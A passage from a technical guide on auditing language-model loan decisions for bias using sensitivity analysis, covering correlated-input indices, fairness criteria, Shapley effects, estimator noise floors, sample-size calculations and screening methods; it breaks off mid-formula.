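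One solution is to compute several indices, some that include the effects of correlation and some that exclude them. *Variance-based sensitivity indices for models with dependent inputs* introduced such indices for engineering models, and Bénesse and colleagues apply four indices to fairness. The method puts the inputs in an order and replaces each one with the part of it that the earlier inputs do not predict. These remainders are independent, so the ordinary definitions apply. The indices are called "full" for the input that comes first, which keeps everything it shares with the others, and "independent" for the input that comes last, which keeps only what is unique to it.

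Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, work out a case in which a function uses only one of two correlated inputs. Let the used input be the applicant's income and the unused one the average income of the neighbourhood. Both follow a normal distribution with variance 1, their correlation is 0.5, and the score equals the applicant's income. (This score has no upper or lower limit, so it resembles log-odds more than a probability.) The four indices are:

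| Index | What it counts | Applicant's income | Neighbourhood income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full first-order | The input's own effect and its correlations | 1 | 0.25 |
| Full total | Its own effect, correlations and interactions | 1 | 0.25 |
| Independent first-order | Its own effect only | 0.75 | 0 |
| Independent total | Its own effect and interactions | 0.75 | 0 |

The full first-order index and the independent total index have the same formulas as the ordinary first-order and total indices, but they can't be read as shares of the variance when inputs are correlated. The full first-order indices add up to 1.25, and the applicant's income has a larger full first-order index than independent total index, which cannot happen when inputs are independent.

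The neighbourhood affects the score only through income, which Bénesse and colleagues call a "bouncing" effect. The neighbourhood's full indices are above zero because people from richer neighbourhoods get higher scores on average, but its independent indices are zero because it makes no difference among people with the same income.

Conversely, a model can use an input whose full first-order index is 0. Suppose the score is the applicant's income minus half of the neighbourhood's income. With a correlation of 0.5, people from a neighbourhood one unit richer have incomes half a unit higher on average, and the model subtracts that half unit. The average score is then the same in every neighbourhood, so the full first-order index is 0, but the independent total index is 0.25. A model could likewise penalise a protected group directly without any visible gap in approval rates, if its members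 had better applications.

Strong correlation can bring even the independent total index close to zero for a factor that the model uses. In the original income example, the index of the applicant's income is 1 minus the squared correlation. It is 0.75 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.02 at 0.99, although the score is the applicant's income in both cases. If two inputs always agree, fixing one also fixes the other, so both have an independent total index of zero whichever one the model uses. This is a serious problem for an auditor who has only the bank's past decisions and wants to know whether the model used gender or a first name that nearly always reveals it.

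An auditor who can write prompts can break the correlation by drawing the levels independently, as in the three-factor example. The first-order and total indices then describe how the model uses each factor, but the auditor needs the real correlations to describe the decisions the bank's real applicants receive. Some combinations may also be impossible. Owen and Prieur give the example of two inputs that can be (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 0) but never (1, 1), so the second cannot change when the first is 1. Similarly, a loan applicant without a job cannot have a current salary, so an auditor should treat employment and salary as a single factor with a level for each possible combination.

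### Fairness criteria as indices

The two standards in the college admissions example correspond to different indices, as Bénesse and colleagues show, and so do other fairness criteria. For a yes-or-no decision and a group attribute such as gender, the correspondence is as follows:

| Criterion | What it requires | What must be zero |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The same approval rate in every group | Full first-order index of the attribute |
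| No disparate treatment | The same decision for people who differ only in the attribute | Independent total index of the attribute |
| Equality of odds | The same approval rate in every group among people who would repay, and again among people who would not | First-order index of the attribute, computed separately among each set of people |
| No disparate mistreatment | The same error rate in every group | Full first-order index of the attribute for errors instead of approvals |

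The first two criteria can conflict. If the neighbourhood is the protected attribute, the model that uses only the applicant's income fails statistical parity but has no disparate treatment. The model that subtracts half of the neighbourhood's income satisfies statistical parity but has disparate treatment.

Statistical parity needs extra care when the output is a continuous score, because the first-order index compares only the groups' means, not their whole distributions. Two groups with the same mean score can still have different approval rates once the bank sets a cutoff.

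The last two criteria compare the decision with a correct answer. The auditor usually has one for a factual question, but a bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid a loan. The independent total index needs no correct answer, and it suits most audits of irrelevant factors. It is the same as the ordinary total index if the auditor has drawn the factors independently.

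### Shapley effects

Shapley effects give one number per input, and these always add up to 100%, unlike the several numbers per input that the four indices give. They come from a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Here the inputs are the team members, and the variance they explain is the earnings.

An input's Shapley effect is the increase in explained variance when that input is added, averaged over all the orders in which the inputs can be added one at a time. In the three-factor example, adding expertise explains nothing more if it comes before opinion and another 0.01 if it comes after. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so the effect of expertise is 0.005 out of 0.06. The shares are 66.7% for qualification, 25% for opinion and 8.3% for expertise. When inputs are independent, this method is the same as splitting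 every interaction equally among the factors involved, as Owen and Prieur explain, and each Shapley effect lies between the input's first-order and total indices.

Shapley's rule is the only one that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the whole, inputs that always contribute equally must get equal shares, an input that never adds anything must get zero, and the shares for the sum of two problems must be the sums of the shares for each. Ruess concludes that, for anyone who accepts these conditions, Shapley effects are the only way to measure fairness. But the conditions are about dividing variance fairly among inputs, not treating people fairly, so someone can accept them without accepting any particular view of how a bank should treat its applicants.

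An example in Ruess shows how easily these effects can be misread. In the rule where one input selects which of the other two counts, the selecting input has a Shapley effect of 1/16 out of a variance of 1/4, or 25% (the paper prints 1/32, but the three effects would then not add up to the variance). The other two inputs together explain half of the variance, yet Ruess concludes that the decision may be called completely unbiased with respect to them, because their effect as a pair is zero. That zero means only that the two inputs do not interact with each other.

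With correlated inputs, Shapley effects are never negative and still add up to 100%. In the example where the score equals the applicant's income, they are 87.5% for the applicant's income and 12.5% for the neighbourhood's, which the model does not use at all. The neighbourhood's share is also 12.5% in the second example, where the model subtracts half of the neighbourhood's income. The share therefore cannot show whether the model uses the neighbourhood's income directly or ignores it. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) also notes that the effects cannot separate interaction from dependence between inputs. A value close to zero is more informative because, as Iooss and Prieur note, it means that the input contributes little to the variance, whether through interactions or through correlations.

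Knowing which input influences the other can settle how to divide their shared variance. Saha, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to a relay race in which the second runner receives the baton late, hands it on even later, and is responsible only for the added delay. One version of their method adds the inputs only in causal order. If living in a richer neighbourhood raises people's incomes, the neighbourhood comes first and gets 25% of the variance in the first income example. If people with higher incomes move to richer neighbourhoods, the applicant's income comes first and gets 100%. The Shapley effects are the average of these two divisions.

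The causal version requires the auditor to know the direction of every influence and assumes that no hidden cause affects several inputs at once. The assumption of no hidden causes is hard to justify for income and neighbourhood, since family wealth probably affects both. The choice between versions also changes the results. When Saha and colleagues applied both to a network trained on COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants in the United States, recidivism was the most important feature under the causal order but ranked second when they averaged over all orders.

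### Effects on the whole distribution

Variance describes how far scores spread around their mean. Gamboa, Gremaud and colleagues (2026), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis*, point out that variance-based indices are less suitable for someone interested in the median or in extreme values. This limitation matters to a bank that approves only applications scoring above a cutoff. In the three-factor example, the scores are 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 when the officer claims expertise, and 0.3, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.7 otherwise, so the mean is 0.5 in both cases. With a cutoff of 0.8, the bank approves a quarter of the applications with claimed expertise and none of the others.

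The Cramér-von Mises index, which Gamboa, Klein and Lagnoux (2015) proposed in *Sensitivity analysis based on Cramér von Mises distance*, compares whole distributions. Choose a cutoff *t* and treat "the score is at most *t*" as a yes-or-no outcome. Let *F*(*t*) be the share of all prompts with that outcome and *Fᵢ*(*t*) the share among prompts with a given level of factor *i*. The index averages the squared difference between the two over the levels of the factor and over cutoffs drawn from the scores themselves. It then divides the result by the average of *F*(*t*)(1 − *F*(*t*)), the variance of the yes-or-no outcome:

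*CVMᵢ* = E[(*Fᵢ*(*t*) − *F*(*t*))²] / E[*F*(*t*)(1 − *F*(*t*))]

For expertise, *Fᵢ* and *F* differ by 1/8 at the cutoffs 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and agree at 0.9. The index is 7/81, or 0.086, while the first-order index is 0. The officer's opinion also gets 0.086, although its average gap is 0.2 and expertise has none. The two inputs get the same index because the opinion's two distributions also differ from the overall one by 1/8 at those four cutoffs. Each opinion distribution always differs in the same direction, whereas for expertise the direction alternates. The index therefore detects a difference between distributions but does not show whether one group generally scores higher.

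The index depends only on the order of the scores, so it is the same for probabilities and log-odds, which removes one arbitrary choice from the audit. If the auditor records only "approve" or "refuse", the index equals the first-order index and offers no advantage over it, because the approval rate fully determines the distribution of a yes-or-no outcome.

An input with a Cramér-von Mises index of zero can still affect the output through interactions with other inputs. Gamboa, Klein and Lagnoux write that an index of zero means the input is unimportant, but this is true only of its effect on its own. In the earlier example, where the output is the product of two features coded −1 or +1, the output's distribution doesn't change with either feature alone, so both have an index of zero. The same paper defines a total index, which is 1 minus the index of all the other inputs taken together,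 and this is 1 for both features.

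## Estimating variance shares from a limited number of model calls

The three-factor loan model has only eight possible prompts, so an auditor can score them all (a full factorial design) and calculate the indices exactly. Each extra two-level factor doubles the number of prompts, so 12 factors require 4,096 calls and 20 require more than a million. With many factors, the auditor has to estimate the indices from a random sample of the combinations.

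### The standard sampling design

Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021) describe the usual design in *sensobol*, the paper on their software package for sensitivity analysis. It starts with two tables of random prompts, A and B. Each has *N* rows, one per prompt, and *d* columns, one per factor. For each factor, the auditor then makes a mixed table by copying A and replacing that factor's column with the one from B. For the officer's opinion, one row of each table might be:

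| Table | Application | Opinion | Expertise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong | Against | Claimed | 0.5 |
| B | Weak | For | Not claimed | 0.3 |
| A with the opinion from B | Strong | For | Claimed | 0.9 |

The A row and the mixed row differ only in the opinion, so comparing them is a swap test. Jansen's estimator of the total index averages the squared differences over all *N* rows:

*STᵢ* ≈ (1/2*N*) Σ (*Y*ₐ − *Y*ₘᵢₓ)² / Var(*Y*)

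The row above contributes 0.4²/2 = 0.08. The average over many rows is 0.02, because A and B have the same opinion in half of the rows, and in half of the others the officer claims no expertise. Dividing this average by the variance of 0.06 gives the correct total index of 0.333.

The B row and the mixed row share only the opinion. Pairs like this give the first-order index through a method called pick-freeze, which freezes one factor and picks new values for the others. If *Y* and *Y*′ are the two scores, then

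*Vᵢ* = Var(E[*Y* | *Xᵢ*]) = E[*YY*′] − E[*Y*]²

This works because the two scores are independent once the opinion is fixed, so their average product for each opinion is the square of that opinion's mean score. The mean scores for the two opinions are 0.6 and 0.4, so E[*YY*′] is (0.36 + 0.16)/2 = 0.26. Subtracting the square of the overall mean, 0.5², leaves 0.01, the variance that the opinion causes by itself.

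Scoring A, B and the *d* mixed tables takes *N*(*d* + 2) calls. With *N* = 1,000 and 12 two-level factors, that is 14,000 calls, more than three times as many as the full factorial design needs. At this *N*, the full design takes fewer calls for up to 13 factors with two levels each, or up to eight with three levels each. It also has no sampling error if the score is a probability.

However, the loan file is usually a factor too, with one level per file. Testing 500 files in all 4,096 combinations of the other twelve factors would take about two million calls. The sampling design can treat the file as a thirteenth factor and needs 15,000 calls.

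With two-level factors, about half of the mixed rows are identical to their A rows. If the score doesn't vary from run to run, the auditor can reuse the A scores for those rows, which cuts the 14,000 calls to about 8,000. The number of calls still grows with every factor, so an auditor with hundreds of factors first needs a screening method that uses fewer calls.

### Why small shares are hard to estimate

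Engineers mostly use sensitivity analysis to find the inputs that matter most, but an auditor usually wants to know whether an index is close to zero, which is where pick-freeze performs worst. With the earlier gap of 3.7 percentage points between two equally large groups, and half of all applications approved, E[*YY*′] is 0.25034 and E[*Y*]² is 0.25. The estimate is therefore the small difference between two nearly equal numbers, each with its own sampling error.

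For a factor with almost no effect, the standard error of the estimated share (the typical size of its sampling error) is about 1/√*N*. With *N* = 1,000, the standard error is 3.2% of the variance, while a 3.7-point gap accounts for 0.14%.

Some versions of the estimator also become less accurate when the average score is large compared with the spread of the scores. Azzini, Mara and Rosati (2020) showed this in *Monte Carlo estimators of first- and total-orders Sobol' indices* by adding 100 to the output of a test function with a variance of about 14. Adding a constant doesn't change any of the indices, but it made the common first-order estimator much less accurate for the inputs that interact. An auditor who works with ratings out of 100 should therefore subtract the approximate mean from every score before estimating the indices.

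Pick-freeze suits inputs like income, whose exact values rarely repeat. A two-level factor allows a much more accurate estimate, because tables A and B contain about 1,000 prompts at each level. The auditor can average the scores at each level, take the gap *D* between the two averages, and compute the variance as *D*²/4. Averaging before squaring removes most of the error. For a factor with no effect, the standard error of the share falls from 3.2% to about 0.07%, with no extra calls.

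This doesn't work if the levels hardly ever repeat, for example if the factor is the exact wording of the officer's comment. Owen (2012), in *Better estimation of small Sobol' sensitivity indices*, proposes an estimator called Correlation 2 that suits this case. Take two unrelated loan files, *r* and *r*′, and three comments, *a*, *b* and *c*. Correlation 2 uses four scores:

*V* = E[(*f*(*a*, *r*) − *f*(*b*, *r*)) × (*f*(*a*, *r*′) − *f*(*c*, *r*′))]

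Each bracket is a swap test on one file. Only comment *a* appears in both, so the average of their product equals the variance that the comment causes by itself. If the comment has no effect and the score is deterministic, both brackets are exactly zero, so the estimate is too.

Owen tested Correlation 2 on a function of three inputs. For an input with a 4.8% share of the variance, it was 4,256 times as efficient as an older estimator, after allowing for the extra calls, and 58 times as efficient as an estimator that used the true mean. But for an input with a 76% share, the true-mean estimator was five times as efficient as Correlation 2. The gain also depends on the function. In another test, Correlation 2 was only about 5.5 times as efficient as the older estimator for a share of 1%. Estimating all the first-order indices with Correlation 2 takes *N*(2*d* + 2) calls, or 26,000 in the example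 with 12 factors.

Zhang and Chen (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation*, which compares six estimators on standard test functions and a model of river flow. They recommend Correlation 2 for shares below 10% and ordinary pick-freeze for shares above 40%. When the share is unknown, they prefer estimators that correct for noise.

Total indices are easier to estimate when they are small, because the squared differences that Jansen's estimator averages are then small too. In an example from *sensobol* with 10,240 runs, one input had a share of about 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.7% to 2.5% for its first-order index and 0.9% to 1.2% for its total index. An input's total index is never smaller than its first-order index, so a small total index also shows that the first-order index is small.

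*A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2020) tested eight formulas for the total index on thousands of randomly generated problems with 3 to 100 inputs. Jansen's was among the best, with a median correlation of about 0.9 between the estimated and true rankings of the inputs. Four of the others had medians of about 0.35 or less and sometimes reversed the ranking.

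The lowest median, about 0.2, came from a formula that uses Owen's product of differences. The formula computes the total index as 1 minus the share of all the other factors together. For an irrelevant factor that share is close to 1, where Owen's method is weak, so this result doesn't count against Correlation 2.

### The noise floor

These comparisons used functions that always return the same output for the same input. Sampled answers from a language model vary even when the input is the same, and some estimators count that variation as part of a factor's effect. The noise floor is the apparent influence an estimator gives for a factor that has no influence.

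Suppose an auditor tests 20 first names with *n* answers each and computes the variance of the 20 averages. Each average is the name's true mean plus a sampling error. If *V* is the true variance between names, the average variance among answers for the same name is Var(*Y*) − *V*, because the two add up to Var(*Y*). The error in an average of *n* answers therefore has a variance of (Var(*Y*) − *V*)/*n*, so the estimate is on average

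*V* + (Var(*Y*) − *V*)/*n*

If the names have no effect, *V* is 0 but the estimate is still Var(*Y*)/*n*. With 50 answers per name, the names therefore appear to cause 2% of the variance. For a factor with two levels, the formula *D*²/4 gives half of this, or 1%, which is seven times the share produced by a 3.7-point gap. Reducing this false share to that of the 3.7-point gap takes about 365 answers per level.

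Jansen's estimator has a much higher floor if the auditor records one sampled "approve" or "refuse" per prompt. Suppose the probability of approval is 0.5 for every prompt. The two answers in a swap test then differ half of the time, even though the factor has no effect, so the average squared difference is 0.5. The estimator divides half of that, 0.25, by the variance of the answers, which is also 0.25, so the factor's total index comes out as 1.

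In the three-factor loan model, the probabilities differ between prompts, so the floor is lower but still very high. Sampling one answer per prompt raises the variance from 0.06 to 0.25, and Jansen's estimator adds the extra 0.19 to the numerator for every factor:

| Factor | Total index from probabilities | From one answer per prompt | From the mean of 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualification | 0.667 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
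| Opinion | 0.333 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Expertise | 0.167 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| A factor without effect | 0 | 0.76 | 0.14 |

Pick-freeze has no such floor, because the errors in the two answers are independent and their product averages to zero. But noise still inflates Var(*Y*), the denominator, so using single sampled answers lowers the opinion's first-order index from 0.167 to 0.04. With 20 answers per prompt the index is 0.144, according to a formula in *Regularizing nested Monte Carlo Sobol' index estimators* (Kouye and Mazo, 2022). Noise therefore widens the gap between the first-order and total indices, which auditors normally read as a sign of interactions. With single answers, a factor that has no effect would have a first-order index near 0 and a total index of 0.76, as if it acted only in combination with other factors.

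Correlation 2 also loses its advantage when each call returns a single sampled answer. For a factor that has no effect in the loan model, its standard error is then about 1.5 times that of pick-freeze at the same *N*, and it needs twice as many calls per sample.

### Removing the noise

The simplest remedy is to use token probabilities. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends them for reducing noise but advises against lowering the sampling temperature to do so. At temperature 0, the auditor sees only the most probable answer, which can hide a large effect.

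Even temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran reasoning systems 30 times on each of six tasks. In the tests that varied temperature, scores spread about as widely at 0 as at 0.7. They suggest the cause may be how providers group requests on their servers, or randomness in the reasoning strategies. In one comparison on a question-answering task, the best strategy beat the next best in only 77% of runs.

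They also divided the variance of the scores on individual questions. Differences between whole runs explained only 0.6% to 1.2% of it, but about a quarter remained unexplained after accounting for task, system, question and run. This remainder is probably mostly the same system answering the same question differently from run to run, which is the noise that affects a swap test.

Auditors without token probabilities can repeat each call to remove the sampling noise. For group averages, they divide the variance among answers at the same level by *n*, the number of answers at that level, and subtract the result from the variance of the averages. Zhang and Chen's printed formula for this estimator omits the division by *n*. For a total index, auditors can run each swap test twice on the same file and multiply the two gaps instead of squaring one. The sampling errors in the two gaps are independent,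 so the product equals the true squared gap on average. Auditors also have to remove the noise from Var(*Y*).

The corrected estimates can be negative. Auditors should report them as they are, because replacing negative values with zero would push the average up again.

Subtracting the noise also saves calls when the levels rarely repeat and the auditor must divide a fixed number of calls between new levels and more answers per level. Zhang and Chen show that without the correction, the error falls with the cube root of the number of calls, so cutting it to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many calls. With the correction, the error falls with the square root, and the same cut takes 100 times as many. They also warn that the correction leaves a bias under Latin hypercube sampling, a popular method that spreads the draws evenly over each input's range.

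An auditor who controls the random seed, which determines the software's random draws, can treat it as another factor. The output is then a deterministic function of the prompt and the seed, and the seed has its own share of the variance. *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (2020) explains this approach for simulations. In a swap test, the auditor uses the same seed for both prompts. Suppose the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and answers "approve" if the number is below the probability of approval. A swap that lowers this probability from 0.9 to 0.6 changes the answer for 30% of seeds, while a swap that doesn't affect the probability never changes the answer.

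This works well for one-word answers. In long reasoning, the same random numbers apply to different words once the two texts diverge, so much of the noise returns. Potatmitis and colleagues note that most providers don't let users set the seed or don't guarantee the same output for the same seed. When seeds are unavailable or unreliable, *Sensitivity Analysis in the Presence of Intrinsic Stochasticity* (2023) describes instead analysing the mean response to each input, which for a language model means averaging repeated answers.

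Auditors can measure the remaining noise by sending the same prompts twice and treating the second round as a swap. Two samples from the same model should differ only by chance. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses this null test before measuring how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour.

### Confidence intervals and sample size

Auditors usually use the bootstrap to get a confidence interval for an index. They draw rows from their results at random, with replacement, until they have as many as in the original sample, and then recompute the index. They repeat this about 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the recomputed values as the interval.

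Resampling to estimate a confidence interval has to keep related prompts together. Kaplan wrote 30 questions for each of two traits and paraphrased each question six times. Answers to paraphrases of the same question are correlated, so Kaplan resamples whole questions. Resampling each trait's 180 prompts individually would make the interval too narrow. A bank that tests several wordings of each loan file should likewise resample whole files.

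For an average gap *D* in yes-or-no decisions, the number of answers needed per level is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*D*²

Here *p* is the approval rate, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the gap (80% power). Detecting a 3.7-point gap near 50% approval takes about 2,900 answers per level. Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many.

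If the auditor varies all the factors at random in every prompt, the same 5,800 answers can be used to test every two-level factor. But testing 12 factors at the 5% level gives a 46% chance of at least one false alarm if none has an effect and the tests are independent. Dividing the 5% by 12 keeps that chance below 5% but increases the number of answers needed to about 5,000 per level.

Sending the same files at both levels usually requires fewer answers, because a strong application tends to get approved either way. If the two answers have a correlation of *ρ*, the auditor needs *n*(1 − *ρ*) pairs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends pairing in general because it requires nothing extra.

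*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found the 3.7-point gap in loan decisions by Claude Sonnet 4. The model approved applicants more often when a sentence in the file identified them as members of a minority religion. With 2,500 pairs, the *p*-value was below one in a million. If the answers had been unpaired, with 2,500 per level and approval near 50%, the same gap would have had a *p*-value of about 0.009. The reported figures imply that the two decisions differed in about one pair in seven. At that rate, about 800 pairs are enough for 80% power to detect this gap in a single test.

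The benefit of pairing varies, and it disappears if every application is equally borderline and the auditor samples the answers independently. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) found that, for image classifiers, pairing cut the variance of the measured change to about a third when the researchers altered the images digitally, but hardly reduced it under the most extreme distortions.

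Using probabilities can reduce the number of model calls even further. If the gap averages 3.7 points, with a standard deviation of 10 points across files, about 57 pairs are enough.

### Showing that a factor does not matter

A non-significant result doesn't show that a factor has no effect. Suppose an auditor collects 500 unpaired answers per level, with approval near 50%, and finds a 1-point gap. The 95% confidence interval runs from −5.2 to 7.2 points, so the data are compatible with both no gap and a 7-point gap. An audit of this size would fail to detect a true gap of 3.7 points almost four times out of five. If a non-significant result were enough to pass an audit, a company could pass by testing its model on very few prompts.

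To show that any gap is negligible, the auditor sets a threshold, such as 2 points, and then checks whether the whole confidence interval lies between −2 and 2. Auditors usually use a 90% interval, which leaves a 5% risk of passing a model whose true gap is at the threshold. Kaplan sets such bounds in advance and, when a test finds no change, reports how large a change could still be hidden.

Ruling out a gap takes more data than detecting one of the same size. If the true gap is zero and the approval rate is near 50%, ruling out a gap of 3.7 points with 80% power takes about 3,100 unpaired answers per level, and ruling out 2 points takes about 10,700. For a two-level factor, the auditor should set the threshold on the gap rather than on its share of the variance. A 2-point gap is only 0.04% of the variance, and using pick-freeze to show that a share is below that would take tens of millions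 of calls.

A small average gap doesn't rule out opposite effects on different files, so the auditor also needs an upper limit on the total index or on the share of decisions that change. The bootstrap can fail to give a useful limit. If none of 1,000 swaps changes a decision, every resample also contains no changes, so the interval runs from 0 to 0. The true share could still be as high as 0.3%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance of seeing no change in 1,000 swaps.

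## Screening hundreds or thousands of inputs

A loan file with its correspondence can run to a thousand words, and an auditor might treat each word as a factor. With two levels per factor, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 302 digits. The standard sampling design avoids testing every combination, but it still takes *N*(*d* + 2) model calls for *d* factors, which is about a million here at *N* = 1,000.

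Screening methods use far fewer calls to find the inputs that matter, so the auditor can limit precise measurement to those. They assume factor sparsity, meaning that only a few inputs have a substantial effect. Woods and Lewis (2015) warn in *Design of Experiments for Screening* that a small experiment can miss important inputs if this assumption is false. Screening also gives less detailed results. Azzini, Mara and Rosati (2022), in *On performing screening analysis with the Innovative Algorithm*, describe it as relying on a qualitative indicator, which separates important inputs from the rest but can't rank them.

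### The average over all factors

Estimating how much a typical factor matters takes little computation. The auditor picks a random prompt and a random factor, runs one swap test and squares the change in the score, then repeats this many times and averages the squares. If the score is a probability, the average over 5,000 tests has a standard error of at most 0.007, whether there are ten factors or a thousand.

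But this average doesn't show how much any individual factor matters. If one factor in a thousand always moves the score from 0 to 1 and the others have no effect, the average squared change is only 0.001. To find that factor, the auditor has to run swap tests on each factor, so the number of tests grows with the number of factors.

Hoyt and Owen (2020), in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, compare three ways to arrange *N* swap tests for each of *d* factors. Using two new prompts for every test takes 2*Nd* calls. Comparing all *d* changes with the same starting prompt takes *N*(*d* + 1). Making the changes in a chain, where each changed prompt is the starting point for the next test, takes *Nd* + 1. Reusing prompts saves calls, but one unusual prompt can then distort many estimates. These shared errors add up when the auditor sums the total indices but partly cancel when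 the auditor compares two factors.

The sum of the total indices is called the mean dimension. It is the average number of factors in a part of the score, with each part weighted by its variance. In the three-factor loan example it is 1.167, and without interactions it would be 1. If the mean dimension is 2, interactions among 100 or more factors can account for at most 1/99 of the variance, or about 1%.

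Hoyt and Owen measured the mean dimension of a neural network that reads handwritten digits from 784 pixels. It was between 1.35 and 1.92 for the scores that the network converts into probabilities. It was higher for the probabilities themselves, between 2.8 and 36 when they drew the pixel values from images of a single digit. The earlier loan example also had an interaction in the probabilities that was absent from the log-odds. Screening methods that assume few interactions should therefore work better on log-odds, although a small image classifier is weak evidence about language models.

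### Morris screening

The statistician Max Morris published one of the most widely used screening methods in 1991. The auditor starts from a random prompt, changes one factor and records the change in the score. The auditor then keeps that change, alters a second factor, and continues until every factor has changed once. For *d* factors, this takes *d* + 1 calls and gives one swap test per factor. Repeating it from *r* random prompts takes *r*(*d* + 1) calls, or 10,010 for a thousand factors and *r* = 10. This is about a hundredth of the number of calls required by the standard sampling design. *Application of sensitivity analysis in building energy simulations* (2012) gives the same ratio for a model with 12 inputs.

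The method reports the mean absolute effect of each factor and the standard deviation of its signed effects. With enough repetitions, the loan example would give:

| Factor | Mean effect | Mean absolute effect | Standard deviation | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualification | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.667 |
| Opinion | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.333 |
| Expertise | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.167 |

Taking absolute values keeps expertise from looking irrelevant, and the standard deviation shows that its effect depends on another factor. But opinion and expertise score the same on both measures, even though opinion's total index is twice as large. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) accordingly calls the method semi-quantitative and says that modellers typically use it for screening.

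Morris designed the method for numerical inputs and divided each change in the score by the size of the step in the input. Unordered levels such as "for", "against" and "none" have no step size, so the auditor must skip the division and draw each new level at random from the others. The sign of an effect then depends on which level came first, so only the absolute effect is meaningful. With three or more levels, the standard deviation also no longer clearly indicates interactions, because a change from "for" to "against" may have a larger effect than a change from "for" to "none". Recording each pair of levels separately solves this but requires more repetitions.

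Woods and Lewis tested the method on two functions of 20 inputs. In the first, six inputs mattered, some only slightly. The method found three of the six with 42 runs, and five with either 84 or 210. In the second, ten inputs had strong effects, and 84 runs were enough to find them all. Neither test produced any false alarms.

Those functions had no random noise. With one sampled answer per prompt, Morris screening has a high noise floor, as Jansen's estimator does. At an approval probability of 0.5, a factor with no real effect gets an estimated mean absolute effect of 0.5. Averaging 20 answers per prompt lowers this to 0.13 but takes 20 times as many calls. Morris screening therefore works much better with token probabilities than with sampled answers.

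It can also miss a factor that matters only in rare settings. If the applicant's name affects the score in 5% of settings, there is a 60% chance that ten repetitions include none of them.

### Testing factors in groups

Group screening tests many factors together and examines smaller groups only if the larger one has an effect, much as laboratories mix blood samples from many people and test them individually only if the mixture is positive. In a version called sequential bifurcation, the auditor scores one prompt with every factor at its first level and another with every factor at its second. If the scores differ, a third prompt with only half of the factors at their second level shows how much of the difference comes from each half. The auditor keeps splitting any group that contributes to the difference, with one new call per split. Finding a single important factor among 1,024 takes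 12 calls, and finding ten takes at most 77.

Testing factors in groups works only if their effects don't cancel. If one factor raises the score by 0.1 and another in the same group lowers it by 0.1, the group appears to have no effect and the auditor discards both. Woods and Lewis note that engineers can often assume that all the effects have the same sign, but an auditor looking for unknown biases rarely can.

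Interactions cause a second problem. Scoring a mirror image of each prompt, with all the levels reversed, keeps interactions between two factors from distorting the group effects. But the method still looks for average effects, so it would discard expertise in the loan example because its average gap is zero. The method assumes that factors with important interactions also have important effects of their own, and Woods and Lewis cite evidence from industrial experiments that this can be false.

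Prompts also become unnatural when hundreds of factors change at once, especially if each one adds a sentence. *TCARD* (2026) proposes designs that limit how many components a prompt contains, partly because too many instructions tend to confuse a model. It demonstrates these designs by using 21 evaluation runs to screen prompt components for school maths problems.

Estimating the total index of each group takes more computation but is safer. The auditor randomly draws new levels for all the factors in a group and averages the squared changes in the score. Squared changes cannot cancel each other out, and a group's total index is at least as large as that of any of its members, so the auditor can discard a whole group if its index is small enough.

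Suppose an auditor divides a thousand factors into 20 groups of 50 and uses *N* = 1,000. Testing the groups takes 21,000 calls. If two groups contain one important factor each, repeatedly halving those groups takes another 24,000. The total is 45,000 calls, whereas testing every factor separately would take about a million. But if many small effects are spread over all the groups, the auditor can't discard any group and saves no calls.

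### Surrogate models

A surrogate model approximates the language model's scores and takes little compute to run. The auditor fits it to the scores from a sample of prompts, then uses it to compute sensitivity indices without calling the language model again. The simplest surrogate is a regression with one coefficient per factor. A Gaussian process, which predicts the score of a new prompt from the scores of similar prompts, can also represent interactions and curved effects.

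In the tests by Woods and Lewis, one Gaussian process method found all six important inputs of the first function with 41 runs, fewer than Morris screening needed to find half of them. For the second function, it found four of the ten important inputs with 41 runs and needed 84 to find them all. A regression fitted to 16 runs did much worse. On the second function, it found six of the ten important inputs but also flagged nine of the ten unimportant ones as important. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* recommends Morris screening when there are too few runs to build a surrogate.

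One method Woods and Lewis tested adds an input with no effect, then repeatedly fills it with random values and refits the surrogate. The results show how important an irrelevant input can look by chance. An auditor could do the same with a made-up factor to measure the surrogate's noise floor.

Surrogates are least reliable for small effects. Auditors usually check a surrogate on new prompts by computing *R*², the share of the variance in the scores that it predicts. A surrogate could leave out group membership completely and still have an *R*² as high as 0.95, because the earlier gap of 3.7 percentage points between two groups of applicants accounts for only 0.14% of the variance, far less than the 5% that the surrogate fails to predict.

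### SPEX and ProxySPEX

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, developed a surrogate for inputs with up to about a thousand parts, such as the words or sentences of a prompt. Their method hides some of the parts behind a placeholder, records the model's output, and repeats this with many different masks. The output is then a function of *n* on-off variables. If *xᵢ* is +1 or −1 depending on whether part *i* is hidden, any such function is a sum over all possible sets *S* of parts:

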